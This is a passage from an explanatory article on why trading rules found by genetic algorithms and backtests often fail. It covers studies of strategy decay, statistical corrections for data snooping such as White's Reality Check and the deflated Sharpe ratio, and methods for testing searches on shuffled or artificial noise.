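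In *The Smart Beta Mirage*, Huang, Song and Xiang (2024) tried to rule out such alternatives. They studied *smart beta* funds, which hold shares according to a fixed rule rather than simply in proportion to company size. Over an average of 13 years before a fund's launch, its index returned 2.77% a year more than its exposure to the market would explain. After launch, the index returned 0.44% a year less than that exposure would explain. The study used index returns for both periods, so the funds' own costs don't affect the comparison.

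The decline was about as large when they compared each index with the oldest one of the same style, so it wasn't just a bad period for that style. It also remained when they left out the years before academics had published the underlying idea, and it was no worse for funds that attracted more money. The decline was larger for indexes the fund company had more control over and smaller for those that several funds shared. Both results suggest that companies had picked rules because they did well in backtests. Companies had a reason to do this, since funds with better backtests attracted more money.

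### Overfitting or competition?

When a published strategy stops working, either overfitting or competition could be the cause, as with the currency rules. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) separates the two by using the gap between the end of a study's data and its publication, which averages 56 months. Overfitting should reduce returns as soon as the data end, while competition should reduce them mainly after publication, when most traders learn about the strategy.

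McLean and Pontiff studied 97 predictors of share returns. Trading on these predictors earned an average of 0.58% a month in the original data. Returns were 26% lower than this between the end of the data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that overfitting could explain, since traders who saw early drafts may have caused some of that drop. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the publications.

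The 26% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could be anything from almost nothing to about half. But other evidence also points to competition. After publication, trading volume in the shares concerned rose by about 19%, and investors bet more against the shares that the predictors rated poorly. Returns fell less for predictors that relied on shares that were costly to trade. The decline remained after McLean and Pontiff allowed for a general downward trend in such profits.

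Returns in the first 12 months after the original data ended were about as high as before, which is hard to reconcile with the overfitting explanation. McLean and Pontiff caution that their estimates for such short periods are imprecise.

Falck and colleagues found less support for competition among traders as the explanation. The Sharpe ratios of the published strategies they studied fell by 43% after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the differences in how far they fell, with newer strategies doing worse. Three signs of overfitting explained another 15%: the number of operations in the strategy's formula and two measures of how much its result depended on a few shares or observations. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a strategy added almost nothing to the explanation.

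The two studies can both be right. If traders removed a similar share of the profit from every published strategy, competition would explain much of the average fall but none of the differences between strategies. The year of publication doesn't separate overfitting from competition either, because in recent years researchers may have tried more formulas and traders may have copied published ideas faster.

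Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, give a more favourable view of published research. They rebuilt 153 strategies and found that 82.4% of those that had originally shown a significant effect still did. In the years after the original studies, 83.3% still had positive returns, though the average return beyond market exposure fell from 0.49% to 0.26% a month. The paper discloses that Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar strategies.

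Jensen and colleagues argue that we should expect some decline even without overfitting or competition. If most true returns are close to zero, a high measured return is probably partly luck. They therefore multiply the measured return by

κ = 1 / (1 + σ²/(Tτ²))

where σ is the standard deviation of monthly returns, *T* is the number of months, and τ is the standard deviation of true returns across strategies. With 35 years of data on average, κ is about 0.9, so an extra point of return in the original data should predict about 0.9 points later.

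In fact it predicted only 0.26 points. Jensen and colleagues concede that the highest returns "may be data-mined or arbitraged down". They also tested the strategies on data from before the original studies, where the figure was 0.57. Overfitting should weaken the link in both earlier and later data, but traders could not have used a study to compete away profits before it existed. The drop from 0.9 to 0.57 therefore suggests some overfitting, and the further drop to 0.26 suggests competition. This split is rough because the estimates are noisy and markets changed in other ways too.

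These results are less encouraging for a rule evolved on a few years of prices. For yearly Sharpe ratios, the same formula becomes κ = τ²/(τ² + 1/T), with *T* in years. Suppose the true ratios of evolved rules are centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With five years of data, κ is then one sixth, so a rule with a backtest Sharpe ratio of 1.5 has an expected true ratio of 0.25. The published strategies kept more of their returns partly because each was tested on decades of data covering many companies.

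### Why the two causes look alike

Two trading rules can both have a Sharpe ratio of 1 over a five-year backtest and about 0 over the next five years, but for different reasons. One was lucky during the backtest, while the other exploited a real pattern until other traders found it. An analyst who sees only the profits can't tell which rule had found the real pattern.

How quickly a rule's performance declines after the backtest is one clue to whether the rule was lucky or lost its edge to competition. Neely and colleagues examined this speed for currency rules. In *Avoiding Overfit Bias*, a post on Quantopian's forum, a user argued that algorithms with excellent backtests typically failed too quickly on new data for competition to be the cause. For a single rule, though, the clue is weak, because in the first year after the backtest the expected Sharpe ratio is 0 for a lucky rule and up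 to 1 for a real one, and the standard error is also 1. McLean and Pontiff could learn from the timing only because they averaged 97 predictors.

Other evidence has to come from outside the profit record. A researcher can check how many rules the search scored, how the rule performed on prices from before the search period, and whether other investors have begun trading the same way. Falck and colleagues note that competition is much less of a concern for private ideas, which leak out slowly. Other traders may still find the same pattern in public prices, but if a secret evolved rule fails within months, overfitting or a simulator error is a more likely cause than competition.

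The right response to a failed rule depends on why it failed. If traders have removed a real pattern, it makes sense to rerun the search on recent prices to find a new one. If the rule was overfitted, the same search will probably return another lucky rule. The new rule may even look better, because the search can now also fit the months in which the old one failed.

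## How do statistical tests correct for the number of rules tried?

A long search will find a rule that looks impressive even in pure noise. A holdout could expose it, but would use up years of data that are already scarce. Several tests instead let the search use the whole record, then estimate how good the best rule would have looked if none of the rules had any merit. These tests work well when the list of rules is fixed in advance, but they are much less reliable for a genetic algorithm, which generates new rules as it searches.

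### Multiplying by the number of tests

Most of these tests produce a *p-value*, the chance that worthless rules would score at least as well by luck. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, multiplies the best rule's p-value by the number of rules tried. If the best of 20 rules has a p-value of 0.001, the corrected p-value is 0.02, which is still significant. The method is safe because the chance that at least one of 20 rules does this well by luck can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

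The Bonferroni correction is often too strict. Romano and Wolf (2005) explain in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* that it in effect assumes the worst possible relationship between the rules. If all 20 rules were copies of one rule, there would be only one test and nothing to correct, but Bonferroni would still multiply the p-value by 20. Trading rules overlap heavily, so a better correction has to measure that overlap.

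### White's Reality Check

In *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000), the econometrician Halbert White corrects for the number of rules tried without having to describe how they overlap. He tests the hypothesis that even the best rule is no better than a benchmark, such as holding the index. The test requires the daily returns of every rule tried, including the failures.

1. For each rule, compute its average daily lead over the benchmark. The largest of these, multiplied by the square root of the number of days, is the observed best score.
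2. Make an artificial history by drawing days from the real record at random, with repeats allowed. Draw them in short runs of consecutive days, so that links between one day and the next mostly survive. Use the same days for every rule.
3. Compute each rule's average lead in the artificial history and subtract its average lead in the real one. What remains is luck, because the subtraction removes any true advantage.
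4. Take the largest of these differences and scale it as in step 1. This is one example of how good the best rule can look by chance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 500 times. The p-value is the share of these lucky best scores that are at least as high as the observed one.

Using the same days for every rule accounts for overlap between rules. Two nearly identical rules do well or badly together in each artificial history, so the second adds almost nothing to the best score achieved by luck.

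White tried the Reality Check on forecasts of the S&P 500. Combining 29 indicators three at a time gave 3,654 models, and each predicted whether the index would rise or fall on 758 days from 1991 to 1994. The best model was right 54.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a simple forecast based on the average past return. Tested alone, it had a p-value of 0.0036. The Reality Check raised the p-value to 0.20, so luck could easily have produced the result.

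A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied the p-value of 0.0036 by 3,654 to get 13, which counts as no evidence at all. The Reality Check p-value of 0.20 is about what 63 independent models would have given. This equivalence is rough, but it shows how much the 3,654 models overlapped.

The test also suits long searches. To add a model, a researcher needs only the best score so far and the 500 lucky best scores, updating any that the new model beats. A genetic algorithm could do this for every rule it scores, without storing the rules' returns.

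### A century of the Dow Jones

The best-known application to trading rules is *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1999). An earlier study had found that 26 simple rules all beat holding cash when applied to the Dow Jones index from 1897 to 1986. Those rules were not chosen for the study by searching through thousands, but traders may have done that search over the decades by remembering the rules that happened to work and forgetting the others.

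Sullivan and colleagues tried to reconstruct that search. They listed 7,846 rules of the kinds that traders had used, including filters, moving averages, range breaks and rules based on trading volume, each with many different settings. They then applied the Reality Check to the best rule in each period:

| Data | Best rule, scored by | Score | p-value alone | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
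| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | yearly return | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | yearly return | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.34 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | yearly return | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.91 |
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | Sharpe ratio | 0.91 | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | Sharpe ratio | 0.87 | below 0.002 | 0.90 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | Sharpe ratio | 0.66 | below 0.002 | 0.99 |

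The two Sharpe ratios for the Dow Jones are almost the same, but only the one from the longer record remains significant after correcting for the number of rules tried. By Lo's formula, a ratio of 0.91 over 90 years is 8.6 standard errors above zero, while 0.87 over ten years is 2.8. The best of 7,846 independent worthless rules would reach about 3.8 by chance. The correction therefore has little effect on a high ratio from a long record, but it can make a similar ratio from a short record insignificant, and evolved rules usually come from short records.

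The early result is probably not just luck, but that doesn't mean anyone could have made money from it. Over the full century, the best rule by return was a five-day moving average that traded about 63 times a year, and costs of 0.27% per trade would have used up all its profit. Sullivan and colleagues think costs were probably higher than that in the early years. When they delayed every trade by a day, to allow for out-of-date prices, the best return fell from 17.2% a year to 7.8%. That return was still significant, but the best Sharpe ratio was not (p = 0.26). The Reality Check corrects for the number of rules tried, but not for errors in the simulated trades.

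An investor who adopted the best-performing rule, the five-day rule, at the end of 1986 would have earned 2.8% a year over the next decade, which is not significantly different from zero. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that cheaper computing and lower trading costs may have removed the old patterns, though they can't rule out that the later years were unusual.

They also note that their correction could be too weak. If traders had tried many other rules that failed, and those rules behaved differently from the 7,846 on the list, the true p-values would be higher. This matters less for their results on recent data, which were already far from significant, than for anyone who uses the test to defend a rule.

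### Bad rules and second-best rules

The p-value of 0.99 in the last row is suspiciously high. If all 7,846 rules had been as good as the benchmark, the best of them would almost always have scored more than 0.66. The likely reason is that many of the rules were much worse than the benchmark, for example because they bet on falls while the market was rising. Step 3 of the Reality Check removes each rule's average, good or bad, so a bad rule has the same chance as any other of producing the best score by luck. Adding bad rules therefore makes it harder for a good one to pass.

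In 2005 the econometrician Peter Hansen published a version that reduces this problem. It makes two changes, which Romano and Wolf also describe. First, it divides each rule's lead by that lead's standard error, so that a rule doesn't dominate the comparison merely because its returns are volatile. Second, if a rule did significantly worse than the benchmark in the real record, the test keeps the rule's poor average in the artificial histories, so the rule will seldom win there. With five years of daily data, this second change applies to rules that are about two standard errors or more below the benchmark.

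A genetic algorithm starts with hundreds of random trees, most of which are likely to lose money after costs. Hansen's version keeps them from making the test miss a good rule that the search finds later.

Both tests check only whether the best rule beats the benchmark. Romano and Wolf designed a procedure to find all the rules that do. It begins like the Reality Check, by finding the score that the luckiest rule would exceed only 5% of the time. Rules that score above this cutoff pass and leave the list. The procedure then calculates a new cutoff for the remaining rules and repeats until no more pass. The cutoff falls as the list gets shorter, but the chance of accepting even one worthless rule stays at about 5%.

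The extra steps help more when the list of rules is short. For ten independent rules, the first cutoff is 2.57 standard errors, and if five pass, the cutoff for the rest falls to 2.32. For 1,000 rules, removing ten leaves the cutoff almost unchanged at about 3.9. The procedure is therefore more useful for choosing among a few fund managers than for screening an evolved population.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

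All these tests require the returns of every rule tried, but the *deflated Sharpe ratio* requires only a few summary numbers, so it is easier to apply to someone else's backtest. Bailey and López de Prado (2014) designed it in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* to correct for both the number of trials and returns that don't follow a bell curve.

The calculation has two parts. The first is the Sharpe ratio that the best of *N* worthless rules would be expected to show:

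SR₀ = s · E[M]

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, and E[M] is the expected largest of *N* standard normal draws, from the earlier formula. The second part compares the selected rule's ratio, SR, with this figure:

DSR = Z( (SR − SR₀)·√(n − 1) / √(1 − g₃·SR + (g₄ − 1)·SR²/4) )

where *n* is the number of returns, g₃ is their skewness (negative if large losses are more common than large gains) and g₄ is their kurtosis (3 for a bell curve, and higher if extreme days are more common). The usual requirement is a DSR of at least 0.95.

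Suppose a search tries 1,000 independent rules on five years of daily prices and returns one with a Sharpe ratio of 2.0. That ratio is about 4.5 standard errors above zero, which looks like overwhelming evidence before correcting for the number of rules tried.

1. If all the rules are worthless, *s* is 0.45. E[M] is 3.26 for 1,000 trials, so SR₀ is 1.46.
2. The formula uses daily ratios, so both figures have to be divided by √252. This gives 0.126 for the selected rule and 0.092 for SR₀, a difference of 0.034.
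3. With 1,260 returns, √(n − 1) is 35.5, and the top of the fraction comes to 1.22. If returns follow a bell curve, the bottom is 1.004.
4. The result is Z(1.21), or about 0.89, so the rule fails.

With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, the result would be 0.87. Step 2 is easy to forget. According to the documentation for fynance's Python function *deflated_sharpe_ratio*, entering a yearly ratio pushes the result to about 1, so almost any rule would pass.

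The 0.89 is the chance that a rule with a *true* ratio of 1.46 would have shown less than 2.0. It doesn't mean the rule has an 89% chance of being good, because the formula doesn't include how common good rules are. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course chapter, wrongly calls the figure "a selection-adjusted probability of genuine skill".

Requiring a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 is a much tougher standard than the number suggests. A single worthless rule has about one chance in 260,000 of reaching a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over five years, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 does is about 0.4%. A Bonferroni correction would therefore accept the rule that the deflated Sharpe ratio rejects. The results differ because the deflated Sharpe ratio formula uses the standard error of a single rule, 0.45, although the best score out of 1,000 varies by only about 0.16 from one search to the next.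 To pass, the selected rule needs a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2, which a search through 1,000 worthless rules would produce about once in 2,000 attempts, rather than the once in 20 that a 0.95 threshold implies.

That extra strictness could be useful if the number of trials is too low, as it often is. The table shows how the result for the same rule depends on *N*:

| Number of trials entered | Best ratio expected by luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
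|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.89 |
| 25,500 | 1.83 | 0.65 |

A seller who reports only the 100 shortlisted rules, instead of the 1,000 the search tried, will pass the test. The buyer can't tell from the rule's returns how many rules the search tried.

Computing *s* from only the surviving rules can also inflate the deflated Sharpe ratio. By the end of an evolutionary run, these rules are often near-copies with similar scores, so *s* can be too small. If it comes out at 0.2 instead of 0.45, SR₀ drops from 1.46 to 0.65, and the deflated Sharpe ratio rises to 0.999. The calculation should use every rule scored, including the early failures.

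### The probability of backtest overfitting

A different approach tests the method of choosing rules instead of the chosen rule. If picking the rule with the best backtest is a good method, the rule that wins on one part of the record should usually do well on the rest. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) turns this idea into a procedure that uses every part of the record for both choosing and testing.

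The procedure divides the record into an even number of blocks and splits the blocks into two equal groups in every possible way. For each split, it picks the rule that did best on the first group and finds where that rule ranks on the second. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which that rule ranks below the median on the second group.

Here are four invented rules and their returns in four blocks of time:

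| Rule | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 0% | −1% | 1% | 8% |
| B | 1% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 7% |
| C | −2% | 5% | −1% | 0% | 2% |
| D | 0% | −2% | 4% | 1% | 3% |

A search would select rule A, which has the highest total. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score is the sum of the returns. There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four:

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Winner's return on the other blocks | Rank there |
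|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 0% | 3rd |
| 1 and 3 | A | 1% | 3rd |
| 1 and 4 | A | −1% | 4th |
| 2 and 3 | B | 2% | 2nd |
| 2 and 4 | C | −3% | 4th |
| 3 and 4 | D | −2% | 4th |

The winning rule ends up in the bottom half in five of the six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 83%. Rule A made all its money in block 1, so whenever that block is used to choose the rule, A makes no profit on the others.

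In practice there are more blocks. The version in fynance's *pbo* uses 16 by default, which gives 12,870 splits. If the rules are independent and worthless, the winner's rank on the other half is random, and the result averages about 50%. According to *Backtesting and Validation*, Bailey and colleagues proposed rejecting a strategy if the result is above 5%.

The probability of overfitting depends on which rules are compared, and it measures only how they rank against each other. Suppose all the rules are worthless but some trade much more often than others. The rule that trades least will lose least in both halves, so the probability of overfitting will be close to zero, although no rule makes money. But if all the rules are variations on one real pattern, they are about equally good, so luck decides their order and the probability can be near 50%.

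Evolved rules create a further problem, because the search has usually used the whole record before the procedure splits it. Suppose the parity of the price happened to fit returns in all 16 blocks, and the parity test spread through the population for that reason. Rules with this test will then do well on both halves of nearly every split, and the result will look reassuring. But the winner's good score on the second half isn't new evidence, because the search already used that half to evolve the rule.

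To avoid this, a researcher has to rerun the genetic algorithm for each split, using only the first half of the blocks. With 16 blocks and 25,500 rules per run, that would take about 330 million backtests. Using six blocks reduces this to 20 splits and about half a million backtests, which is easily manageable, but makes the estimate coarser.

### How high should the bar be?

Some researchers prefer a simpler fix, which is to require a higher t-statistic in every study. The usual cutoff of 2.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05 for a single test. Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu argued that this was too lenient for finance because so many people have searched the same data. They counted at least 316 factors that researchers had tested as explanations of share returns (Harvey 2013), and recommended that a newly discovered factor have a t-statistic of at least 3.0.

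Raising the t-statistic cutoff from 2.0 to 3.0 raises the required Sharpe ratio from 0.9 to 1.34 for a rule with five years of data. But a cutoff meant for hundreds of published factors is too low for a genetic algorithm. About one in 740 worthless rules will exceed 3.0 by luck, so a search through 25,500 independent worthless rules would find about 34 that pass. Keeping the chance of even one false success at 5% would require a cutoff of about 4.6.

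A related method reduces the reported Sharpe ratio by a percentage, called a *haircut*, that depends on the number of tests. The haircut is calculated from a corrected p-value. For example, a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over ten years has a t-statistic of 3.16 and a p-value of 0.0016. If the rule was the best of 100, Bonferroni raises the p-value to 0.16. A single rule with that p-value would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.45, so the haircut is 55%. For a rule with a ratio of 1.5, the same steps give a haircut of only 22%. Cutting every backtest by the same percentage would therefore reduce the best results too much and the mediocre ones too little.

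Harvey and Liu, in *Backtesting*, say that the user must choose the significance level and the correction method, and needs "some judgment specifying the number of tests". They provide a program that shows how much the haircut changes with these choices. The program can also calculate the lowest profit a strategy would need to be statistically significant, which the CFA Institute (2016) describes as a benefit for practitioners. A user could then decide, before starting a search, whether any realistic profit would convince them.

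The main objection to a high bar is that it throws out real signals. Imagine again 1,000 evolved rules, of which 50 have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and the rest are worthless, and test them all on 16 years of new data:

| t-statistic required | Good rules that pass | Worthless rules that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 25 | 22 |
| 3.0 | 8 | 1.3 |
| 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

Raising the cutoff from 2.0 to 3.0 removes nearly all the worthless rules, but also two thirds of the good ones that passed at 2.0. At 4.6, hardly any rules pass. The best cutoff depends on the consequences of mistakes. An investor who can put a little money into each of 47 rules may be happy with a cutoff of 2.0, because half of those rules are good. Someone who will put everything into one rule has more reason to prefer 3.0.

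Jensen and colleagues found that most published strategies still show an effect, which suggests that a very strict significance threshold would have excluded many real patterns. This finding is less relevant to evolved rules, which are probably worthless much more often than published strategies.

White considered a similar worry about the Reality Check, that a good model's p-value might keep rising as researchers continued to search. He showed that this can't happen indefinitely if the number of models is fixed and the record keeps growing, because the evidence for a good model eventually outweighs the correction. He expected the same to hold for a growing number of models, as long as their complexity is controlled. A genetic algorithm that evolves large trees on five years of prices has neither a growing record nor controlled complexity.

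### Counting the trials of an evolutionary search

All these corrections except a fixed t-statistic cutoff need either a complete list of the rules tried or a good estimate of their number, and neither is easy to get for a genetic algorithm.

A single run of Allen and Karjalainen's design scores up to 25,500 rules, but the program needs to keep only the current 500 and the best rule so far. The final population is therefore a small and unusually successful sample of the trials. Earlier runs also count as trials, including those a researcher abandoned because of a bug or a disappointing result, and so do earlier choices of features and fitness score. Most of this can be recorded, since five years of daily returns for 25,500 rules is about 32 million numbers, which fit easily on a laptop. But nobody can record all the earlier research that suggested which building blocks to use. CXO Advisory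 notes that such inherited trials are one reason correcting Sharpe ratios had long seemed impractical.

The formula needs the *effective* number of trials, meaning how many independent rules would produce an equally good best score by luck. Because the trials overlap, this number is lower than even a complete count of the rules tried. If every pair of worthless rules has the same correlation ρ, their expected best score is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent rules. So 1,000 rules act like about 55 independent ones at a correlation of 0.5, and like four at 0.9.

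Real trials are correlated to varying degrees, so a researcher has to estimate the effective number of independent trials from their returns. CXO Advisory describes a 2018 method that groups trials with similar returns into clusters and counts each cluster as one independent trial. This is reasonable for a search that covers its options evenly, but it could badly undercount the trials if applied only to a final population, where nearly all the rules are alike because they share ancestors. A researcher might find three clusters and conclude that the search made three independent trials, when it had tried thousands of rules and bred from the luckiest.

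No count of trials can correct for the fact that a genetic algorithm learns from its earlier trials. In the earlier example of 32 cells, a search needed only 33 backtests to reach an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.0 on pure noise. The deflated Sharpe ratio for *N* = 33 is 0.99, so this worthless rule passes easily. With independent random rules, it would take about 150,000 trials to produce a best Sharpe ratio of 2.0.

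The Reality Check has the same weakness if it includes only the rules that the search visited. In each artificial history, it takes the best score among those 33 rules. But if that history had been the real one, the search would have visited different rules and found one that fitted it as well as the chosen rule fits the actual history. The best scores from the artificial histories are therefore too low, and so is the p-value.

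The direct remedy is to repeat the whole search on data that contain no pattern. A researcher can shuffle the order of the daily returns, rebuild the prices from them, run the genetic algorithm again with the same settings, and record the best score. After a few hundred repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled histories on which the best score was at least as high as on the real one. In the example with 32 cells, the best score averages 2.0 on shuffled data, so a score of 2.0 on real data would be no better than the average result from noise. The researcher doesn't need to estimate the number of trials or how much they overlap, because each repetition includes both.

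For a search the size of Allen and Karjalainen's, 500 repetitions would require about 13 million backtests, which would take under four hours at a thousandth of a second each. The comparison is still imperfect because shuffling also breaks up the calm and turbulent periods of a real market, which can change how well rules score by luck. The test also repeats only the computer's search. If the researcher tried six fitness scores on the real prices and kept the best one, all six must also be tried on every shuffled history, so the researcher has to remember them all.

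## Can the search itself be made less likely to fit noise?

A researcher can reduce the risk of fitting noise, but not eliminate it, by checking whether past prices contain anything worth learning and by changing the search so that fewer flukes survive. Most of these changes work against rules that are very long or whose profit comes from a few lucky days. The parity rule is short and its lucky days are spread across the record, so many of these changes don't remove it. Restricting the building blocks can keep it out, and repeating the search on successive periods will usually expose it.

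### Is there anything to learn?

When evolved rules fail on new data, either the prices held no usable pattern or the algorithm failed to find one. In *Failure of Genetic-Programming Induced Trading Strategies*, Chen and Navet designed pretests to tell these two cases apart by comparing genetic programming with two simpler methods.

One baseline is a random search of equal size. If evolution breeds 500 rules over 100 generations, the random search creates about 50,000 rules at random, then picks winners on the same training and selection periods. Breeding adds nothing if the evolved rules don't outperform those winners.

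The other is *lottery trading*, which buys and sells at random. To make the comparison fair, the lottery has to trade about as often as the evolved rules and spend about as much time in the market:

1. Measure the evolved rules' average number of trades and average time in the market over the test period.
2. Draw a number of trades and a time in the market at random, each within 20% of those averages.
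3. Cut the days in the market into separate stretches, one for each purchase and sale, and insert them at random among the days out of the market.

Pereira's benchmark also matched time in the market, but lottery trading matches trading costs as well.

Chen and Navet tried this on share indexes for Canada, Japan and Taiwan, each over three two-year test periods, and counted each combination of index and period as a separate market. For each market they made 50 evolutionary runs, 50 random searches and 100 lottery runs.

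| Evolution beats the lottery | Random search beats the lottery | Verdict | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Something to learn | 4 |
| Yes | No | Perhaps something to learn | 2 |
| No | Yes | Perhaps, but evolution overfits | 0 |
| No | No | Nothing to learn | 3 |

Evolution significantly beat random search in three of the nine markets and was never significantly worse. The verdicts also fit the results of an older program that colleagues had written separately, which made 17% to 52% in the four promising markets and lost money in two of the three hopeless ones.

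Beating a lottery is a weak test, though. In two of the four promising markets, Chen and Navet's program returned 5% and −4% while the index gained more than 30%. They also note that when evolution beat the lottery, random search usually did too, which suggests that evolution was finding only simple patterns.

The statistics probably overstate the evidence as well, because they treat the 50 runs as independent. Suppose all 50 return the same worthless rule, which is in the market half the time, and the index has a volatility of 20% a year. Over two years, luck will typically put that rule 14 percentage points above or below the average lottery result. The average of 100 lottery runs has a standard error of only 1.4 points, so the rule would appear significantly better than the lottery about 40% of the time. Real runs differ from one another more than this, but the error rate could still be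 well above the intended 5%. The pretest also uses results from the test period, so a researcher who then improves the algorithm needs a new holdout.

### Running the search on noise

An earlier pretest, which Chen and Navet credit to Kaboudan, compares how well genetic programming predicts a real price series and a shuffled copy of it. Shuffling destroys the order of the prices, so any pattern the search finds in the copy is spurious. If genetic programming predicts both equally well, the real series probably contains nothing to forecast.

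Shuffled prices can give a p-value for a selected rule, as described earlier, and can also reveal faults in the search before it uses real prices. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) recommends running the complete workflow, including data preparation, tuning and trade timing, on several kinds of artificial data. Some of these histories have unpredictable returns but alternate between calm and turbulent periods, a pattern that shuffling would destroy. Another adds the bid-ask bounce, to catch simulators that let rules trade at prices nobody was offering.

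A high score on the noise used for the search is expected. When Nikolopoulos picked the best of 1,000 worthless candidates, its absolute t-statistic averaged 3.48 on the search data. On later noise it averaged 0.80, the same as for a candidate picked at random. A workflow that regularly does better than that on later noise is leaking information or benefiting from a simulator error, because noise contains nothing to learn.

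Noise runs can also show that a model's behaviour means less than it seems to. Nikolopoulos trained a deep-learning model to trade an S&P 500 fund, and it took positions on 69% of calm days and 89% of turbulent ones. On 30 artificial histories with no predictable returns, the same workflow took positions on 69% of calm days and 79% of turbulent ones, so trading more often on turbulent days isn't by itself evidence that the model had discovered something about turbulent markets. The model had no significant advantage over holding the fund.

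Researchers have to compare results on real prices with results on noise, because a worthless rule can beat buy-and-hold more than half the time. In *Genetic Algorithms, Trading Strategies and Stochastic Processes*, Chen, Lin and Tsao evolved rules on 1,000 short series of pure noise, with 70 returns for training and 35 for testing. The rules beat buy-and-hold in 58% of the series, and in 61% when the experiment was repeated. Their Sharpe ratio was also much higher, at about 2.7 against 1.6 for buy-and-hold, though average profits were not significantly different.

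Chen, Lin and Tsao suggest that short random series sometimes contain real signals by accident. A simpler explanation is that the rules were often out of the market. Each return had a standard deviation of 10%, so most series lost value even though the average return was zero, because a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves an investor down 1%. Their figures imply that the rules held the asset on roughly 40% of days. Holding it on a random 40% of days would beat buy-and-hold in about 59% of series and raise the Sharpe ratio by reducing the variation in results.

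### Shorter rules

A tree with hundreds of nodes has room to memorise individual months. Seshadri discouraged such trees by multiplying each rule's fitness by

5 / max(depth, 5)

where depth is the number of levels in the tree. A rule with up to five levels keeps its full score, and one with ten levels loses half.

The average rule shrank from 343 nodes to 10. It fitted the training data less closely, turning $1,000 into $11,269 instead of $17,126, but did better on the test data.

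Researchers disagree about why short rules should do better. Seshadri cites theoretical arguments that simpler models predict better, but also the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who argued that overfitting depends on how many models a search considers and not on how complex they are. For trading rules the two are linked, because there are few short rules to consider. Seshadri counted the possible rules of each depth, using 13 indicators. The earlier upper limit for the best of *N* worthless rules then shows how well the best of them could look on noise:

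| Levels in the tree | Possible rules | Upper limit on the expected Sharpe ratio, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 156 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 48,672 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4.7 billion | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3 |

These limits hold no matter how the search uses its earlier trials, because they cover every rule it could have reached. This avoids the main problem with counting an evolutionary search's trials. But the limits are useful only for very short rules. Seshadri's penalty starts above five levels, where noise could in principle already produce a ratio of about 4.

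The penalty would not affect the parity rule, whose tree has only three levels, or four if the rule is joined to a moving-average rule with *and*. Adding "the price is even" and "the price is odd" would raise the number of basic conditions, such as comparisons between two indicators, from 156 to only 158. A stricter penalty would exclude real patterns that take a long rule to describe, but it would still not exclude the parity rule.

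### Scoring rules on changing data

Another approach is to require a rule to perform well on more than one stretch of prices. Allen and Karjalainen do this with a selection period, but most of the rules that passed it failed later. Chen and Navet call the value of such a period an open question.

In *Evolving intraday foreign exchange trading strategies utilizing multiple instruments price series*, Cirillo, Lloyd and Nordin (2014) evolved rules for trading the dollar against the yen on five-minute prices. They chose rules either by training score alone or with an extra selection period. Both methods found rules that made money on later data, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra period was necessary.

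A selection period can only help choose among the rules the search produces. If the parity test has already spread through the population, all of those rules may contain it.

The search can also change the training data as it goes. In *Development of interpretable machine learning algorithms for multi-objective optimization of financial portfolios*, Paroli evolves formulas for ranking shares. One version divides the training data into equal blocks and scores the formulas on a different block each time. A formula that made all its money in one month then does well only when the block containing that month is used.

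This is less effective against parity. Suppose the parity rule has a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over five years, with its luck spread evenly. It will make money in about 69% of three-month blocks, and so will a real rule with the same ratio. A real rule with a ratio of 0.5 will lose money in about 40% of the blocks, so the search may throw it out after one bad score.

Paroli's other version uses *bootstrapped fitness*, which scores each formula on artificial histories resampled from the real record, as in White's Reality Check. Any given day is missing from about 37% of these histories, so a rule that depends on one lucky day will do badly in those that omit it.

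Averaging a rule's scores across many resampled histories changes little, because its average return is almost the same as its return in the original backtest. The search has to reward consistency instead, for example by using the score that a rule exceeds in 90% of the histories. For a parity rule with a five-year ratio of 1.0, that score is still about 0.4. Most other rules also lose about 0.6, so the parity rule keeps its place in the ranking.

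### Building blocks and votes

Restricting what the search can express is more effective. Nikolopoulos searched pure noise with 400 candidates of one kind at a time, and counted how often the winner looked statistically significant:

| Kind of candidate | Average t-statistic of the winner | Winner significant on search data | Winner significant on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated noise features | 3.21 | 100% | 6.6% |
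| Boosted decision trees, varied settings | 2.56 | 88% | 4.7% |
| Trend-following rules | 2.19 | 64% | 5.0% |
| Linear models, varied settings | 1.82 | 36% | 5.4% |

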